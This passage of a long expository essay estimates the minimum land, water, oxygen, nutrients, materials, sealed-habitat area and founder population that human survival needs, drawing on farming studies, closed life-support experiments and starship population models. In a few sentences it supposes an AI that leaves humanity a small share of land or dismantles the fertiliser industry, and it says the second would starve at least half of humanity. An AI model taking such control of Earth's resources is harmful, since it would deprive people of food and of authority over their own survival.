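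The table gives the total land needed at each area per person, for everyone alive and for a population of one million. The shares are of Earth's total land area, 149 million square kilometres.

| Way of feeding people | Land per person | 8.3 billion people | Share of Earth's land | One million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current American diet | 1.08 ha | 90 million km² | 60% | 10,800 km² |
| Present world farmland | 0.58 ha | 48 million km² | 32% | 5,800 km² |
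| American vegetarian or vegan diet | 0.13 ha | 10.8 million km² | 7% | 1,300 km² |
| Leanest Dutch diets | 0.04–0.08 ha | 3.3–6.6 million km² | 2–4% | 400–800 km² |
| Jeavons's hand gardening | 0.037 ha | 3.1 million km² | 2% | 370 km² |
| Potatoes in New Zealand | 0.0155 ha | 1.3 million km² | 0.9% | 155 km² |

The row at 0.13 hectares is the best guide to a diet that could keep everyone healthy with ordinary farming. It comes from American yields, but Poore and Nemecek's worldwide data give nearly the same area per person. The sunlight calculation also comes fairly close, with 8.3 million square kilometres at an efficiency of 0.05 percent. The lower rows require Dutch or New Zealand yields everywhere, or billions of expert gardeners. (Even the potatoes would take slightly more land than bacterial protein made with solar power.)

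For one million people, 1,300 square kilometres is a square 36 kilometres on a side, or one part in 115,000 of Earth's land.

Only about a tenth of Earth's land is cropland, so expressing the requirement for billions of people as a share of all land makes it look easier to meet than it is. At 0.13 hectares each, 8.3 billion people would need an area equal to two-thirds of present cropland, or about 7 percent of all land. If an AI left humanity 7 percent of the land, chosen without regard to soil and climate, people would not have enough to eat. A million people would need less than a hundredth of 1 percent of present cropland and could live on some of the best of it.

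### What raises the minimum

The areas in the table include only the fields that grow the food. A population that had to survive on its own would also need land for fuel, seed and stocks, and enough land to get through bad years.

Boyd and Wilson found that growing fuel for the machinery would add only about 10 percent to the land needed, with 110 hectares of canola supplying enough biodiesel for the 1,140 hectares of potatoes. Seed also takes part of the yield, which the Dutch calculation put at 2 percent for wheat and rapeseed, 5 percent for beans and 7 percent for potatoes.

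Peters and colleagues counted only productive cropland, so their figure of 0.13 hectares excludes fields that were idle or fallow, or whose crops had failed. A farm that left a fifth of its land unused each year would need 25 percent more land than it harvested.

Losing artificial fertiliser would have a much larger effect. Jeavons estimates that growing a vegan diet conventionally takes 7,000 square feet per person with fossil fuels and 21,000 to 28,000 without them, three to four times as much. Fossil fuels power farm machines and provide the raw material for most nitrogen fertiliser. His figures are rough, and he was promoting an alternative to conventional farming, but historical data point to a similar change. According to *On the potential for crop yield increases to spare land*, the world had 0.76 hectares of cropland per person in 1900, before factories made nitrogen fertiliser from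 air, and 0.22 hectares in 2022. Better seeds and pest control account for part of the fall, and farmers in 1900 also had to feed working horses.

If the cropland needed to feed each person on a vegan diet tripled from 0.13 hectares, a vegan world would need about twice as much cropland as exists. On these estimates, an AI that left all cropland intact but dismantled the fertiliser industry would leave at least half of humanity without food.

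Manure can replace factory fertiliser, but its nutrients come from the land that fed the animals. In a Guatemalan trial published by the United Nations University, researchers spread 8.7 tonnes of chicken manure on one hectare and planted it mostly with maize, beans and pumpkins. The hectare provided more than 80 percent of the food items that a family of five needed, and 12 times as much maize as they ate. The surplus maize alone contained enough calories for about 16 more people. However, the hens that produced the manure had eaten crops from other fields, and the researchers also spent 513 dollars on feed for the farm's own animals, so the harvest required more than one hectare of land.

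The effect of irrigation on yields depends on the climate, so no single rate converts irrigation water into hectares of land. Current yields include the benefit of irrigation where farmers use it, so losing that water would increase the land needed. The Foodprint model now calculates the irrigation water and fertiliser each diet uses, but reports them separately from land.

The land a household needs can also depend on the season, so a farm with enough land on average over the year may still have too little in some months. *Seasonality and nutrition-sensitive farming in rural Northern Ghana* estimates that an average household needs 1.43 hectares to grow its own food at average yields, or 1.02 hectares with the best attainable grain yields. The minimum is set by the area needed between August and October, the second half of the rainy season, when the fields must also produce much of what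 the household will eat later.

Harvests can fall too far for any ordinary safety margin to cover. Boyd and Wilson used two estimates of how much a nuclear winter, the cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, would reduce yields of frost-resistant crops in New Zealand. The estimated loss was 8 percent after a small nuclear war and 61 percent after a very large one. To harvest the same amount of food, farmers would need 9 percent more land after the small war and about 2.6 times as much after the large one. These figures are specific to New Zealand, where the surrounding ocean would soften the cooling.

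Stored food can replace some of this spare land. Saving one year's supply over ten years takes 10 percent more land during that decade, not counting spoilage. With another 10 percent for fuel, the requirement rises from 0.13 to about 0.16 hectares per person, or from 7 to 9 percent of Earth's land for 8.3 billion people. These figures assume that fertiliser and irrigation remain available and the climate stays normal.

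Even with the worst of these multipliers, a fourfold increase from losing fertiliser, a million people would need only 5,200 square kilometres, or 0.0035 percent of Earth's land. Having all their fields in one place would be a greater problem, because a single drought or crop disease could destroy the whole harvest. Splitting the same area among several distant regions would reduce that risk but require transport between them.

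## Water, air, nutrients and materials

Crops need water, carbon dioxide and minerals as well as land and light, and people need oxygen, drinking water and shelter. Living things use up almost none of these materials. The water a person drinks soon leaves the body, the oxygen leaves as carbon dioxide and water, and nitrogen and phosphorus leave in excrement. The share that survival requires therefore depends on how much passes through people and their crops each year, how much is tied up at any moment, and how large the planet's supply is.

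### Water

An adult needs about 3 litres of water a day, including the water in food, and more in hot weather or during hard work. That is 9 cubic kilometres a year for 8.3 billion people. Washing and cleaning take more. *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards*, by Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues, sets the household supply for a decent life at 50 litres per person per day, or 150 cubic kilometres a year for everyone.

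Growing food takes far more water than either. Plants open pores in their leaves to let in carbon dioxide, and water vapour escapes through them. Wheat and rice lose roughly 500 kilograms of water for each kilogram of dry plant matter they make. Maize loses about half as much, because C4 plants can capture carbon dioxide with narrower pores. A person living on 100 watts eats about half a kilogram of dry food a day. If half of the plant is edible, the crop has to make a kilogram of dry matter a day and loses about 500 litres of water. For everyone on Earth, that comes to 1,500 cubic kilometres a year.

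Real farming uses more water, since some evaporates from bare soil, people waste food, and animals eat much of the harvest. The world's cropland returns about 7,000 cubic kilometres of water to the air each year, or 2,300 litres per person per day.

Rain and snow bring about 110,000 cubic kilometres of water to land each year. About 40,000 of this runs off in rivers or seeps into aquifers that feed them, and the rest evaporates or passes through plants. Most crops grow on rain that never reaches a river. The 1,500 cubic kilometres are 1.4 percent of the rain and snow that fall on land, and the 7,000 are about 6 percent.

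Vélez-Henao and colleagues estimated how much water from rivers and aquifers a decent life requires in 176 countries, counting irrigation, households and industry but not the rain that falls on fields. The requirement ranged from 98 cubic metres per person per year in Zambia to 334 in Bangladesh, and food accounted for 51 to 85 percent of it. At their world average of about 208 cubic metres, today's population would need 1,700 cubic kilometres a year, equal to 4 percent of river flow.

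Eating less meat saves a lot of land but hardly changes this figure. Halving meat consumption cut the world's requirement by less than 1 percent and raised it in 32 countries. In the database behind the estimate, a kilogram of rice takes 1.7 cubic metres of water and a kilogram of meat takes 0.06 to 0.4, so a diet that replaces meat with irrigated rice can need more water from rivers.

People run short of water long before they use 4 percent of the world's river flow, because most of it is in the wrong place or comes at the wrong time. The Amazon alone carries about a sixth of the flow through a region where few people live. Much of the rest runs off in floods, and people can practically reach only about a third of the total. Water is also too heavy to move far in the amounts that crops need. Supplying the crops that feed one person means moving half a tonne of water a day, whereas the food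 itself weighs about a thousandth as much when dry, so dry countries import grain.

Some water shortages have little to do with rainfall. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has one of the world's largest rivers, yet Vélez-Henao and colleagues found that the country would have to increase its water use by 267 percent for its people to have a decent life. The shortage is mainly of pumps, pipes and irrigated fields.

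With enough energy, people could use desalinated seawater instead of river water. The oceans hold about 1.3 billion cubic kilometres of water, and a modern desalination plant uses about 3 kilowatt-hours to turn a cubic metre of it into fresh water. Desalinating 500 litres per person per day would take about 60 watts, somewhat less than the body uses, and desalinating today's 2,300 litres would take nearly 300 watts. Pumping the water inland would take additional energy.

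### Oxygen and carbon dioxide

The atmosphere contains far more oxygen than people use. Burning carbohydrate releases 477 kilojoules for every 32 grams of oxygen consumed, so a body running at 100 watts uses about 0.6 kilograms a day. The world's 8.3 billion people use 1.8 billion tonnes a year. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes, enough for 670,000 years of breathing if nothing renewed it.

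People could not use all the oxygen in the atmosphere, because they would suffocate while much of it remained. But people live in towns at 4,000 metres, where each breath contains about 40 percent less oxygen than at sea level. Human breathing would take more than 200,000 years to remove a third of the supply.

People do not depend on forests to keep the air breathable from year to year. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning them all would use about 0.1 percent of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Burning fossil fuels uses about 20 times as much oxygen each year as human breathing does, and it has barely reduced the total.

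Carbon dioxide makes up only about 425 parts per million of the air, so there are nearly 500 molecules of oxygen for each one of carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide in the atmosphere contains about 900 billion tonnes of carbon. Land plants take up around 120 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and would use it all up in under eight years if respiration, decay and the oceans returned none.

The minimum food for one person, which supplies 100 watts, contains 0.22 kilograms of carbon a day, and the whole plant contains about twice that. To feed everyone at this level, crops would have to capture 1.3 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or one part in 700 of the carbon in the air. People breathe out most of the carbon in the food within days, and the rest returns to the air as the straw rots.

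Crops depend more on the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air than on the total amount. C3 plants such as wheat and rice stop gaining carbon when the concentration falls to around 50 parts per million, and their yields fall well before that. An industry that took carbon from the air as a raw material could therefore starve people without affecting their breathing. Removing nearly all the carbon dioxide would mean collecting about 3 trillion tonnes of gas, compared with 400 trillion tonnes to remove a third of the oxygen.

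### Nitrogen and phosphorus

Protein is about 16 percent nitrogen, so the 57 grams of protein a day in the Dutch land model contain 9 grams of nitrogen. That is 3.3 kilograms a year per person, or 28 million tonnes for the world's population. The air contains 140 million times as much nitrogen, but plants cannot use nitrogen gas until it is converted into ammonia or nitrate. Some bacteria do this, many of them in the roots of beans and clover, and so do fertiliser factories.

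Factories make fertiliser containing about 110 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, four times what people need to eat. Crops take up about half of the nitrogen that farmers apply, and livestock excrete most of what is in their feed. A factory uses about 40 megajoules to fix a kilogram of nitrogen, so fixing the 3.3 kilograms each person needs to eat every year, with none reused, would take about 4 watts per person. Losing the factories would severely reduce yields, but the nitrogen itself could hardly run out.

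Phosphorus has no such reserve in the air. An adult needs about 0.7 grams a day, or 0.26 kilograms a year, and everyone together needs 2.1 million tonnes a year. Farmers spread about ten times as much on their fields, nearly all of it from phosphate rock. Companies could profitably mine more than 70 billion tonnes of this rock at present. These reserves contain roughly 10 billion tonnes of phosphorus, and about two-thirds of them are in Morocco and Western Sahara. At the present rate of mining, they would last about 300 years.

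Adults excrete almost exactly as much nitrogen and phosphorus as they eat. If all of it went back to the fields, the same atoms could feed people indefinitely. The real minimum is therefore a stock that keeps circulating, plus whatever is needed to replace losses. If a person eats an amount F each year, a full trip from soil to food to body and back takes T years, and farmers recover a fraction r, then

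circulating stock = F × T, and yearly replacement = F × (1 − r).

If phosphorus takes two years to complete a cycle and farmers recover 90 percent of it each time, each person needs about 0.5 kilograms in circulation, in addition to the 0.6 or so in the body, mostly in bones. Replacing losses would take 26 grams per person a year, or about 210,000 tonnes for the world's population. Known reserves would last more than 40,000 years at that rate.

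Ordinary farms fall far short of this, although sealed life-support systems recycle some materials much more completely. Soils also bind phosphorus in forms that roots cannot absorb, so a field needs a larger stock than the formula gives. Soil bacteria turn lost nitrogen back into gas, which a factory can fix again. Lost phosphorus, however, washes into the sea and settles in sediment, and geological uplift takes millions of years to bring it back to land.

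### The mass of people and of what they have made

Bar-On and colleagues estimate that human bodies contain about 60 million tonnes of carbon, or one part in 9,000 of the carbon in all living things. *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size* reports that they assumed a body is 70 percent water and half of the rest is carbon. On those assumptions, carbon is 15 percent of body weight, and humanity weighs about 400 million tonnes, or one part in 15 trillion of Earth's mass (6 × 10²⁴ kilograms).

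Livestock contain about 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon, more than people do. People and livestock together should therefore weigh a little under 1.1 billion tonnes, which agrees with the figure of about 1.1 billion tonnes for humans and domesticated mammals in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). Crops contain about 10 billion tonnes of carbon. Crops and livestock thus outweigh the people they support many times over, but crops are only about 2 percent of all plant matter.

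Buildings, roads and machines weigh much more. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) adds up the solid objects that people had made and were still using. It takes yearly records of the materials entering use since 1900, subtracts what people had demolished or discarded, and extends the trend to 2020. The total was about 1.1 trillion tonnes, give or take 6 percent, which is roughly the dry weight of all living things. Most of it was concrete, gravel and sand.

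That is 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, or about one part in 5 billion of Earth's mass. People were adding 30 billion tonnes a year, so the total is now probably closer to 1.3 trillion tonnes. The count leaves out waste, mine spoil and soil that builders move. A wider definition that includes farms and discarded waste gives about 30 trillion tonnes, which is still only 5 parts in a billion of Earth's mass.

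Most of that mass is iron and rock far below any mine, so these fractions are a poor measure of how easily people could get the materials. But concrete needs only common rock, sand and water, so people could make more of it almost anywhere if they had the energy.

### Materials and energy for a decent life

Researchers usually estimate how much of this mass a decent life requires by starting from decent living standards, a list of goods and services that Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min proposed as the material basis of well-being anywhere in the world. *Material Requirements of Decent Living Standards* (Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk, 2023) calculates how many tonnes of material it takes to provide them. It allots each person 15 square metres of housing, 2,100 kilocalories and 50 litres of water a day, 2.4 kilograms of new clothes a year, about 8,300 kilometres of travel a year, and a share of schools,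 hospitals and public buildings. It also includes a phone for everyone over ten and one laptop per household of four.

They then worked out what objects would provide these services and what materials the objects contain, using a database that traces products back through their supply chains. The result has two parts. The stock is everything that has to exist at one time, and the footprint is the material people have to extract each year for food, fuel and repairs. For anything that lasts, yearly replacement equals the stock divided by its lifetime. For example, a person's share of a house contains 18.5 tonnes of concrete and lasts 80 years, so builders must replace 0.23 tonnes a year.

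The stock of materials came to 43 tonnes per person. Homes, vehicles and other things that serve people directly make up 32 tonnes, and buildings account for 98 percent of that. The other 11 tonnes are in infrastructure such as roads, power plants and factories. For 8.3 billion people, the total is about 360 billion tonnes, which is a third of what humanity had made by 2020 and one part in 17 billion of Earth's mass.

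The footprint was 6 tonnes a year, ranging from 3 to 14 depending on how people live. The low figure assumes apartment buildings that use a lot of wood, a vegan diet based on potatoes, and less driving. The high figure assumes tower blocks, a diet of meat and rice, and electric cars. The estimate is probably too low because it omits hospital beds, school desks, computer servers and many other things. But it also includes things nobody needs to survive, such as cars, which account for 19 percent of the footprint.

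Excluding mine spoil and crop residues, a decent life requires about 5 tonnes of materials per person a year, while people use 30 tonnes in the United States, 22 in China and 19 in Germany (Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk, 2024, *Correction to “Material Requirements of Decent Living Standards”*).

*Small increases in material stocks to achieve decent living standards globally* (Streeck, Veléz-Henao and colleagues) gives a slightly lower figure for the necessary stock, 38 tonnes per person, with regional averages from 29 in South Asia to 50 in China and its neighbours. It leaves out the gravel and sand under roads, which may explain some of the difference. Bringing everyone up to this level would add only about 12 percent to the material already in use worldwide. At recent rates of construction, builders working on nothing else could have finished by 2030.

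In *Providing decent living with minimum energy*, Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues used much the same list to estimate energy needs. They multiplied the amount of each service by the energy needed to provide it with the most efficient technology available, then added up the results for 119 countries. For instance, producing food takes about 3 kilojoules per kilocalorie, so a diet of 2,100 kilocalories a day takes 2.3 gigajoules a year, not counting the energy in the food itself. They counted final energy, such as electricity at the socket or fuel in the tank, which excludes the heat lost at power plants.

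The world average was 15.3 gigajoules per person per year, or 485 watts, and countries ranged from 13 to 18.4 gigajoules. Food and transport took about 3 gigajoules each. At the world average, today's population would need about 4 terawatts, or one part in 43,000 of the sunlight Earth intercepts. Supplying all of it as electricity from solar farms with the median productivity in Leger and colleagues' data would take about 410,000 square kilometres, or 0.3 percent of Earth's land.

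This minimum is optimistic because it assumes that people replace nearly all existing buildings with advanced ones, live four to a household and travel mostly by public transport. The average rose to 24 gigajoules with somewhat more consumption, to 26 with less advanced technology, and to 40, or about 1,270 watts, with both. Adding up a list of needs also tends to give too low a total, as Millward-Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge, because it is easier to forget something than to count it twice. Even so, *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* (2026), a review of 96 studies, found that providing basic goods for everyone would take much less energy than people now use on consumption beyond those basics.

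Bare survival takes even less energy. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues cite an estimate that foragers in the late Stone Age each used about 5 gigajoules a year, or 160 watts, for food and cooking fires. But foraging could support less than 1 percent of today's population. Billions of people can live only by farming, which needs tools, transport and fertiliser even if nobody owns consumer electronics.

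### The scarcest input

The table compares what 8.3 billion people need with the planet's supply. The food and water rows, except household water, show needs for bare survival, and the last row shows needs for a decent life.

| Input | Need per person | Need for everyone | Planet's supply | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water lost by food crops | 500 litres a day | 1,500 km³ a year | 110,000 km³ a year of rain and snow on land | 1 in 73 |
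| Household water | 50 litres a day | 150 km³ a year | 40,000 km³ a year of river flow | 1 in 260 |
| Carbon captured by food crops | 0.43 kg a day | 1.3 billion tonnes a year | 900 billion tonnes in the air | 1 in 700 |
| Drinking water | 3 litres a day | 9 km³ a year | 40,000 km³ a year of river flow | 1 in 4,400 |
| Phosphorus in food | 0.7 g a day | 2.1 million tonnes a year | 10 billion tonnes in minable rock | 1 in 4,700 |
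| Oxygen | 0.6 kg a day | 1.8 billion tonnes a year | 1.2 million billion tonnes in the air | 1 in 670,000 |
| Nitrogen in food | 9 g a day | 28 million tonnes a year | 3.9 million billion tonnes in the air | 1 in 140 million |
| Buildings, roads and goods | 43 tonnes | 360 billion tonnes | 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, the mass of Earth | 1 in 17 billion |

Fresh water is the scarcest by this measure, and present farming uses more than four times the share in the first row. But rain replaces it every year, and desalination could supplement it. The share needed is much smaller for phosphorus, but phosphorus is harder to replace because no other element can substitute for it in living cells. Once people had used up the rich deposits, they would have to recover it from waste or from ordinary rock, which is only about 0.1 percent phosphorus.

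A million people would need 260 tonnes of phosphorus a year in their food, even without recycling. Their crops would use about 6 cubic metres of water a second, the flow of a small river.

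## How small a self-sustaining settlement can be

Sealed habitats give the most direct measurement of how little people can live on, because experimenters can weigh everything a crew eats, drinks or breathes, whether it comes from inside or enters through an airlock. These habitats rely on closed life support, which recycles air, water and nutrients. The system's closure for a given material is the fraction it regenerates instead of importing.

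### BIOS-3

Soviet scientists built BIOS-3, an underground steel chamber of 315 cubic metres, in the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk in 1972. *Bios-3* (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, 1997) describes three long experiments with people inside. A crew of three stayed for six months in 1972–73. Another three began a four-month stay in 1976–77, though one left early, and two men stayed for five months in 1983–84.

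In the last experiment, the two men had 63 square metres of crops, or about 32 each, and nearly two-thirds of that area was wheat. The system regenerated all their oxygen and water, and the crops supplied about 77 percent of their food by dry weight. Most of the rest was freeze-dried meat, because nobody seriously considered a vegetarian crew.

Without recycling, each man would have needed 13 kilograms of supplies a day. With recycling he needed 0.6 kilograms, so recycling met about 95 percent of his needs by weight. That figure overstates the system's independence, because water accounts for more than four-fifths of the 13 kilograms. Only about 20 percent of the minerals were recycled. The crew dried and stored their faeces, burned the straw and did not return the ash to the crops, so the plants needed 350 grams of fresh chemicals per person per day.

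Salisbury and colleagues put the growing area per person at 13 square metres for 85 percent closure, 30 for 95 percent, and 56 for 99 percent, where the crops supply all the food. The last figure is a projection, since no BIOS-3 crew lived at that level of closure.

Several things went wrong. When the scientists let air circulate between the crops and tanks of algae, wheat became sterile and potatoes stopped growing, apparently because the algae gave off a toxic gas, according to *Agriculture for Space*, a history by the NASA plant scientist Wheeler (2017). In the second experiment, nickel, chromium, aluminium and lead from solder, steel and filters built up in the plants and water to 10 to 20 times their starting levels. The microbe populations never stabilized. In the longest runs, carbon dioxide stayed at 1 to 2 percent of the air, far above the level at which plants stop responding to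 it. Decades later, *Modeling of gas exchange in the BIOS-3 closed ecosystem* still discussed possible explanations for the high carbon dioxide.

Small habitats are hard to keep stable because they store so little. The air in BIOS-3 held about 90 kilograms of oxygen, and each crew member used oxygen about twice as fast as a body running at 100 watts. At that rate, two men would have used a third of the oxygen within 12 days if the plants had died. Humanity, breathing at the same rate, would take about 100,000 years to use a third of the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere.

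### Biosphere 2 and later habitats

Biosphere 2, a glass enclosure of 12,700 square metres in the Arizona desert, was a far larger experiment. Eight people lived in it from 1991 to 1993 with a miniature rainforest, savanna, desert, marsh and ocean. According to Wheeler, about 2,000 square metres of farmland supplied 80 percent of their food. That is 250 square metres per person, so a complete diet would have required about 310 at the same yields. Each crew member initially lost around 10 kilograms.

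Oxygen in Biosphere 2 fell from 21 percent of the air to 14 percent, and the managers eventually pumped more in, according to *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*. Microbes breaking down organic matter had used up oxygen and released carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned that carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the building's concrete absorbed some of it first. Nearly all other materials stayed inside, but electricity came from outside. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* gives the average supply as 700 kilowatts, or 88 kilowatts per person.

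Chinese researchers have run the longest recent experiments. At Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory at Beihang University in Beijing, three people spent 105 days with 69 square metres of crops. They recycled all their oxygen and water and grew 55 percent of their food. The plants could absorb the carbon dioxide exhaled by one man and two women, but not by three men.

A second run there lasted 370 days, from May 2017 to May 2018. *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support* reports that two teams of four took turns, so the longest unbroken stay was 200 days. The two plant cabins had 120 square metres of floor, or 30 per person inside. The crews grew more than 35 crops, including wheat, potatoes, soybeans and strawberries. *Positive mood-related gut microbiota in a long-term closed environment* describes the system as completely airtight.

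In 2016, four people in Shenzhen spent 180 days in cabins with four greenhouses and 25 kinds of plants. *Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation* reports that the operators ventilated the cabins whenever oxygen fell below 19 percent or carbon dioxide became too scarce for the plants. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that over the months the crew ate more of their own vegetables and less fat, and that their intake fell from about 2,600 to 2,000 kilocalories a day, which is slightly less than the round figure for bare survival.

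The Closed Ecological Experiment Facility in Japan came closest to providing a complete diet. Its 150 square metres of crops fed two people and two miniature goats, in runs of no more than four weeks.

| Habitat | People inside | Length of run | Growing area per person | Food grown inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Palace 1, first run | 3 | 105 days | 23 m² | 55% |
| BIOS-3, last run | 2 | 5 months | 32 m² | 77% of dry weight |
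| Closed Ecological Experiment Facility | 2, with 2 goats | up to 4 weeks | 75 m² | nearly all |
| Biosphere 2 | 8 | 2 years | 250 m² | about 80% |

NASA worked more on growing crops than on supporting crews. From 1988 to 2000, its Biomass Production Chamber in Florida grew wheat, potatoes, soybeans and lettuce on 20 square metres of stacked shelves, with nobody living inside. Yields were good but usually lower than the best from smaller chambers. Wheeler suggests that small plots get extra light at their edges and more attention per plant, and that gases from the plants may have built up in the larger chamber.

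In separate NASA tests in Texas, 11 square metres of wheat under strong lamps supplied one person's oxygen. The first trial lasted 15 days, according to *Biologically-Based and Physiochemical Life Support and In Situ Resource Utilization*. In a later 91-day trial with four people, the wheat renewed the air for one and machines did so for the other three. NASA then started work on a much larger facility, with two farm modules of about 80 square metres each, but abandoned it around 2000.

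Water is easier to recycle than food. The International Space Station recycles water with machines, but almost all the crew's food comes from Earth. Before NASA had an advanced recycling system, water took up nearly half of the cargo that shuttles carried to the station, according to FIU News' *Water recycling is paramount for space stations and long duration missions* (2025). In 2023 NASA announced that the station had reached 98 percent water recovery. For someone who uses 3 litres a day, raising recovery from 90 to 98 percent cuts the yearly resupply from 110 litres to 22.

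### Power for the lamps

At 56 square metres per person, 465,000 square kilometres of indoor crops could feed everyone alive. That is 0.3 percent of Earth's land, about a third of the area the New Zealand potatoes would need. A million people would need 56 square kilometres.

The area is small because lamps light the crops day and night. The lamps in BIOS-3 drew about 400 kilowatts from a hydroelectric station. That was 200 kilowatts for each of the two men in the last run, compared with the roughly 100 watts a human body uses. Better equipment could avoid most of the lamps' power use. By the designers' figures, the crops at that level of closure needed only 4.6 kilowatts of usable light per person, so about 98 percent of the electricity was wasted.

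Growing a complete diet takes 8.5 kilowatts of usable light per person. Even lamps that wasted nothing would use 71 terawatts to feed everyone, about four times humanity's present energy consumption. Typical solar farms supplying that electricity would cover about 870 square metres per person, 15 times the area of the crops. With lamps that turned half of their electricity into usable light, the solar farms would need 0.17 hectares per person, more than the 0.13 hectares needed to grow a vegetarian diet in open fields. Indoor farming therefore saves land only if the power comes from another source, such as nuclear reactors or collectors in space.

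A sunlit greenhouse avoids the double conversion. Plants can use about half of the energy in sunlight, so roughly 87 square metres of average ground receives 8.5 kilowatts of usable light. In practice, a greenhouse can need much more area. Biosphere 2 used 310 square metres per person. Feeding everyone at that rate would take 1.7 percent of Earth's land and would also require glass and cooling.

The growing area also leaves out the industry that made the equipment. BIOS-3 needed stainless steel, xenon lamps, catalysts, pumps and fertiliser salts, and its crew made none of them. The experiments lasted two years at most, too short for much of the equipment to wear out. Salisbury and colleagues considered the machinery more likely to fail than the organisms, because plants and algae, unlike pumps, can regenerate themselves.

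### A settlement without a planet

NASA's *Space Settlements* describes a space settlement designed during a ten-week study in 1975. The rotating ring, now known as the Stanford torus, would house 10,000 people and grow their food. It would have 670,000 square metres of living space, or 67 per person.

The settlement would weigh 10 million tons, 95 percent of it radiation shielding, according to Wikipedia's *Stanford torus*. That is about 1,000 tonnes per person, with 950 tonnes of shielding and 50 tonnes of everything else, including the structure and the air. The 50 tonnes are close to the 43 tonnes of buildings, roads and goods that a decent life requires on Earth. The shielding mostly replaces Earth's atmosphere. It weighs 14 tonnes per square metre of living space, compared with about 10 tonnes for the air above a square metre of Earth.

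Housing 8.3 billion people this way would take 8.3 trillion tonnes, or about one part in 700 million of Earth's mass. A million people would need a billion tonnes. These figures come from a design, and nobody has built anything like it.

Other designs differ enormously in mass per person. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) compares plans for starships in which people would live for many generations. A stack of rings for 100,000 people would have a mass of 100 tonnes per person, excluding fuel. Another design, for 250,000 people, would need 800,000 tonnes per person, and a version with seas nearly 9 million. The main difference is how much room people get, since the heavy ships imitate thinly settled countryside and the light one imitates a suburb.

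The number of people a habitat can hold grows with its volume, while the shielding it needs grows with its surface area. At the same shape and population density, ten times as many people need only 4.6 times as much shielding, so smaller habitats need more material per person.

### Enough people to avoid inbreeding

Most research on minimum populations comes from people who study starships, whose crews can't take on new members during the journey. The lowest serious estimates are around a hundred people. In *Computing the minimal crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) simulated a 6,300-year journey on a ship with room for 500. For each year, their program determined who died, randomly paired men and women of childbearing age, and determined which couples had a child. It excluded related couples. In year 2,500, a disaster killed 30 percent of the crew.

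With 50 founders, about half of the simulated voyages succeeded. With 68 founders, 94 to 98 percent did, and with 98 founders all of them did. (The program ran each case a hundred times, and a hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent.)

The 98 people were only the founders of a lasting population that grew to around 450. The result also depends on strict control of births. The program allowed women an average of three children while the ship had space and stopped new pregnancies when it was nearly full. Under a fixed rule of two children per woman, even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years, because some people were infertile or died early, so two children per woman were too few to replace everyone.

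Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because the program left out mutation, natural selection and genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants from one generation to the next. Geneticists measure drift with the effective population size, Nₑ. This is the size of an idealised population, with random mating and equal chances of having children, that would lose variation at the same rate as the real one. The idealised population loses a fraction of its variation in each generation equal to

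1 / (2Nₑ).

A population with an effective size of 50 loses 1 percent of its genetic variation per generation. The loss is a tolerable 5 percent after five generations, but it reaches 88 percent after 210 generations, or about 6,300 years. With an effective size of 500, the loss over the same 210 generations is 19 percent.

Conservation biologists have long used the rule of thumb that a species needs an effective population of 50 to avoid the harm of inbreeding in the short term and 500 to stay able to adapt. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, notes that some researchers want to double both numbers. The actual population has to be larger than the effective one, since it includes children and old people, and some adults have many more children than others.

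In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended a far larger population of 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage of only 150 years, with 40,000 as a safe choice. About 23,400 of the 40,000 would be of reproductive age, and he treated that number as the effective size. At that ratio, an effective size of 500 to 1,000 corresponds to only about 850 to 1,700 people, so the drift formula alone cannot explain his recommendation.

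Smith's figure is high because he asked for more than survival. *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* quotes him asking an audience of space planners, "Do you want to just squeak by, with barely what you can get?" He wanted at least 10,000 people to arrive in good health, a number close to the natural breeding populations of humans and other vertebrates, and he assumed at least one severe catastrophe on the way.

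Smith's simulations suggested that about 2,000 people could last for some centuries if only births, deaths and the supply of partners mattered. But a small population can collapse by chance even without inbreeding. In one set of runs, several isolated villages each began with 1,000 people, and one collapsed after a random disaster left too few people of the right age and sex to form couples. Hein, Smith and colleagues now favour several linked villages of 500 to 1,000 people, which can exchange partners but isolate themselves during an epidemic.

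Studies with less demanding criteria give still lower numbers. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) looked for the smallest initial group that would keep at least ten members for 28 years. The answer was 22, according to *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth*. That period is only about one generation, so the result does not measure the risk of inbreeding.

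| Estimate | Founders | Test |
|---|---|---|
| *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* | 22 | At least 10 people remain after 28 years |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | No inbreeding for 6,300 years, with controlled births |
| Smith's simulations | about 2,000 | Births keep up with deaths for a few centuries |
| Smith's recommendation | 14,000–44,000 | A large, healthy population after 150 years and a catastrophe |

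### Enough people to do the work

A genetically healthy group can still die if it cannot make what it needs. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, estimated that a cut-off Mars settlement would need at least 110 people to keep functioning, based on a comparison of the hours of work that survival requires with the hours people have.

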